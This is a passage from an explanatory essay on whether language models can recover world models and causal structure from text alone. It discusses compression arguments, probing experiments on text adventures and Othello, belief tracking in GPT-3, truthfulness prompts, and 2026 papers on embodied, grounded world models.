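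A model can encode text in fewer bits by inferring something the text never mentions. Suppose an encyclopedia has two kinds of author, and each kind picks facts at random from its own list of eight, with no overlap between the lists. A model that ignores authorship has to choose among 16 facts every time, which takes 4 bits per fact, or 40 bits for an article of ten. A model that infers the kind of author from the opening fact needs 4 bits for that fact and 3 for each of the other nine, a total of 31 bits, or nine fewer.

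Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles from a similar encyclopedia, which also had authors who believed everything on both lists, even where the lists contradicted each other. A probe identified the kind of author from the network's activations with 98 per cent accuracy. When Andreas set the starting state to the average for one kind of author, the network produced that kind of author's beliefs 89 per cent of the time.

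The hidden variable can also be the state of an object. In 2021, Belinda Li, Maxwell Nye and Andreas applied probes to language models processing text adventures and simple laboratory instructions. The probes recovered the properties and relations of objects with up to 97 per cent accuracy, even when the text only implied them. After the researchers edited the activations to represent a full beaker as empty, the models never wrote an instruction to pour it out.

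But a hidden variable improves compression only if it improves predictions. Storing one evening's record of the dog and the neighbour takes about 1.47 bits whichever of them is the cause, so even perfect compression of those records would not reveal the direction. The direction would affect compression if the text included complete and truthful reports of people making the dog bark. If barking brings the neighbour, a model with the correct direction needs about 0.47 bits on average to store whether the neighbour came, while a model with the direction reversed needs 1 bit. The compression argument therefore depends on the same kind of text as the reply to the causal hierarchy theorem. Andreas also warns that networks often learn the wrong hidden variables, sometimes because the data are not enough to identify the right ones.

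Text depends directly on what writers believe, and on the world only through those beliefs. Andreas gave GPT-3 a story about Pat, who watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. When the story said Pat was a physicist, the model wrote that Pat expected them to fall at the same rate. When it said Pat had never seen the demonstration, the model wrote that Pat expected the ball to land first, and added that this was wrong. The model had apparently learned the physics, the common mistake, and who tends to make it.

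Tracking beliefs may also make false reports less damaging. Stephanie Lin and colleagues tested models on questions whose most common answer online is wrong. With an ordinary prompt, about 38 per cent of the answers were truthful. With a prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", the figure rose to 58 per cent. It fell below 20 per cent when the prompt gave examples full of conspiracy theories. The models had learned more of the truth than they usually wrote, though 42 per cent of their answers were still wrong with the Professor Smith prompt.

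### From doing tasks to knowing the world

Even if text contains enough evidence, some philosophers would hesitate to call what a model learns from it knowledge, because the model has had no contact with what the text describes. In *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*, Gomes and Shyam (2024) argue that such contact isn't required. Following Alexander Bird, they argue that existing knowledge can support new knowledge just as well as direct experience can. Historians, for example, know a good deal about Napoleon without having met him. Gomes and Shyam argue that text remains connected to the world because people have spent centuries recording the results of observation and experiment.

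A weakness of the comparison is that historians know what an army is before they open the archive, whereas the octopus starts with nothing to help it interpret the messages. The argument shows that contact is unnecessary at many steps, but not how a learner with only text takes the first one. Compression might explain this if the patterns in text are rich enough to favour one interpretation over the others.

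*From task structures to world models* (Yildirim and Paul, 2023) treats the question as a matter of degree. A system has *instrumental knowledge* if it can perform a wide range of tasks well. It has *worldly knowledge* if it does so using a world model whose structure matches the relevant things and processes. A program might translate between two languages very well by tracking how words and phrases correspond, with little information about the objects they name.

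When asked ten times whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball, GPT-4 correctly chose the ball on the box every time. When "ball" and "box" were replaced with "sphere" and "cube", it gave the wrong answer eight times out of ten. The physics had not changed, so the model was probably relying on how often people write the familiar phrases. However, this is only one pair of questions, put to a model from 2023.

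Yildirim and Paul also speculate that compression could turn instrumental knowledge into worldly knowledge, because a compact description of the text might capture the processes that produced it. Their best evidence comes from a small language model that researchers trained on lists of randomly chosen legal moves in the board game Othello. Probes could recover the whole board from the model's activations, and when the researchers changed the activations to represent a different board, the model's predicted moves changed to suit the new position.

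Everyday physics is a much harder case. The Othello model trained on more than a million games, which densely covered a small world where each square had its own token. People do not write about cups and tables so systematically. An accurate world model may also take a great deal of computation, and a rough one is good enough for most tasks. Yildirim and Paul therefore expect language models to recover only as much of the world as their tasks make worthwhile. If so, text could contain causal structure that a capable model never learns, because the model can predict well enough without that structure.

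### Language before the world, or after it

Two papers from 2026 draw different lessons from these limits. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (Alaswad, Alrahhal et al., 2026) treats text as partial evidence of how the world changes. Each sentence leaves out some of the underlying state, so different states can lead to the same sentence. "The cup is on the table" is true whether the cup is full or empty, in the middle of the table or about to fall off. The paper concludes that text alone cannot fully determine how the world works, and that more text may not help unless the learner has some built-in preference among the possible explanations.

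This is the problem of the dog and the neighbour on a larger scale. But Alaswad and colleagues go too far when they describe collections of text as records of correlations only, since people also write about what they did and what happened next. Text was sufficient in one case from their own work, where they wrote the rules of a game in ordinary language and then turned them into a working simulator. Rules are unusually helpful text, though, because they state what every action does.

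Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* that current AI development reverses the natural order. Animals build world models by acting, and people attach language to models they already have, whereas engineers often start with a language model and add vision and movement later. Some biological structure precedes experience. Grid cells, for example, show organised activity before an animal has explored its surroundings, and movement then aligns this activity with the real world.

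If this is right, it supports part of the origin claim, because the people who wrote the text relied on world models that evolution had helped to build. A learner might still be able to work backwards from the text to some of that structure. Pezzulo and colleagues accept that language models extract subtle regularities of the physical and social world, but doubt that these are enough for a robot that has to pass someone a fragile cup. The robot needs to know where the cup is, which a camera can show but no training text could contain. It also needs to know how firmly to hold the cup, which people can seldom put into words.
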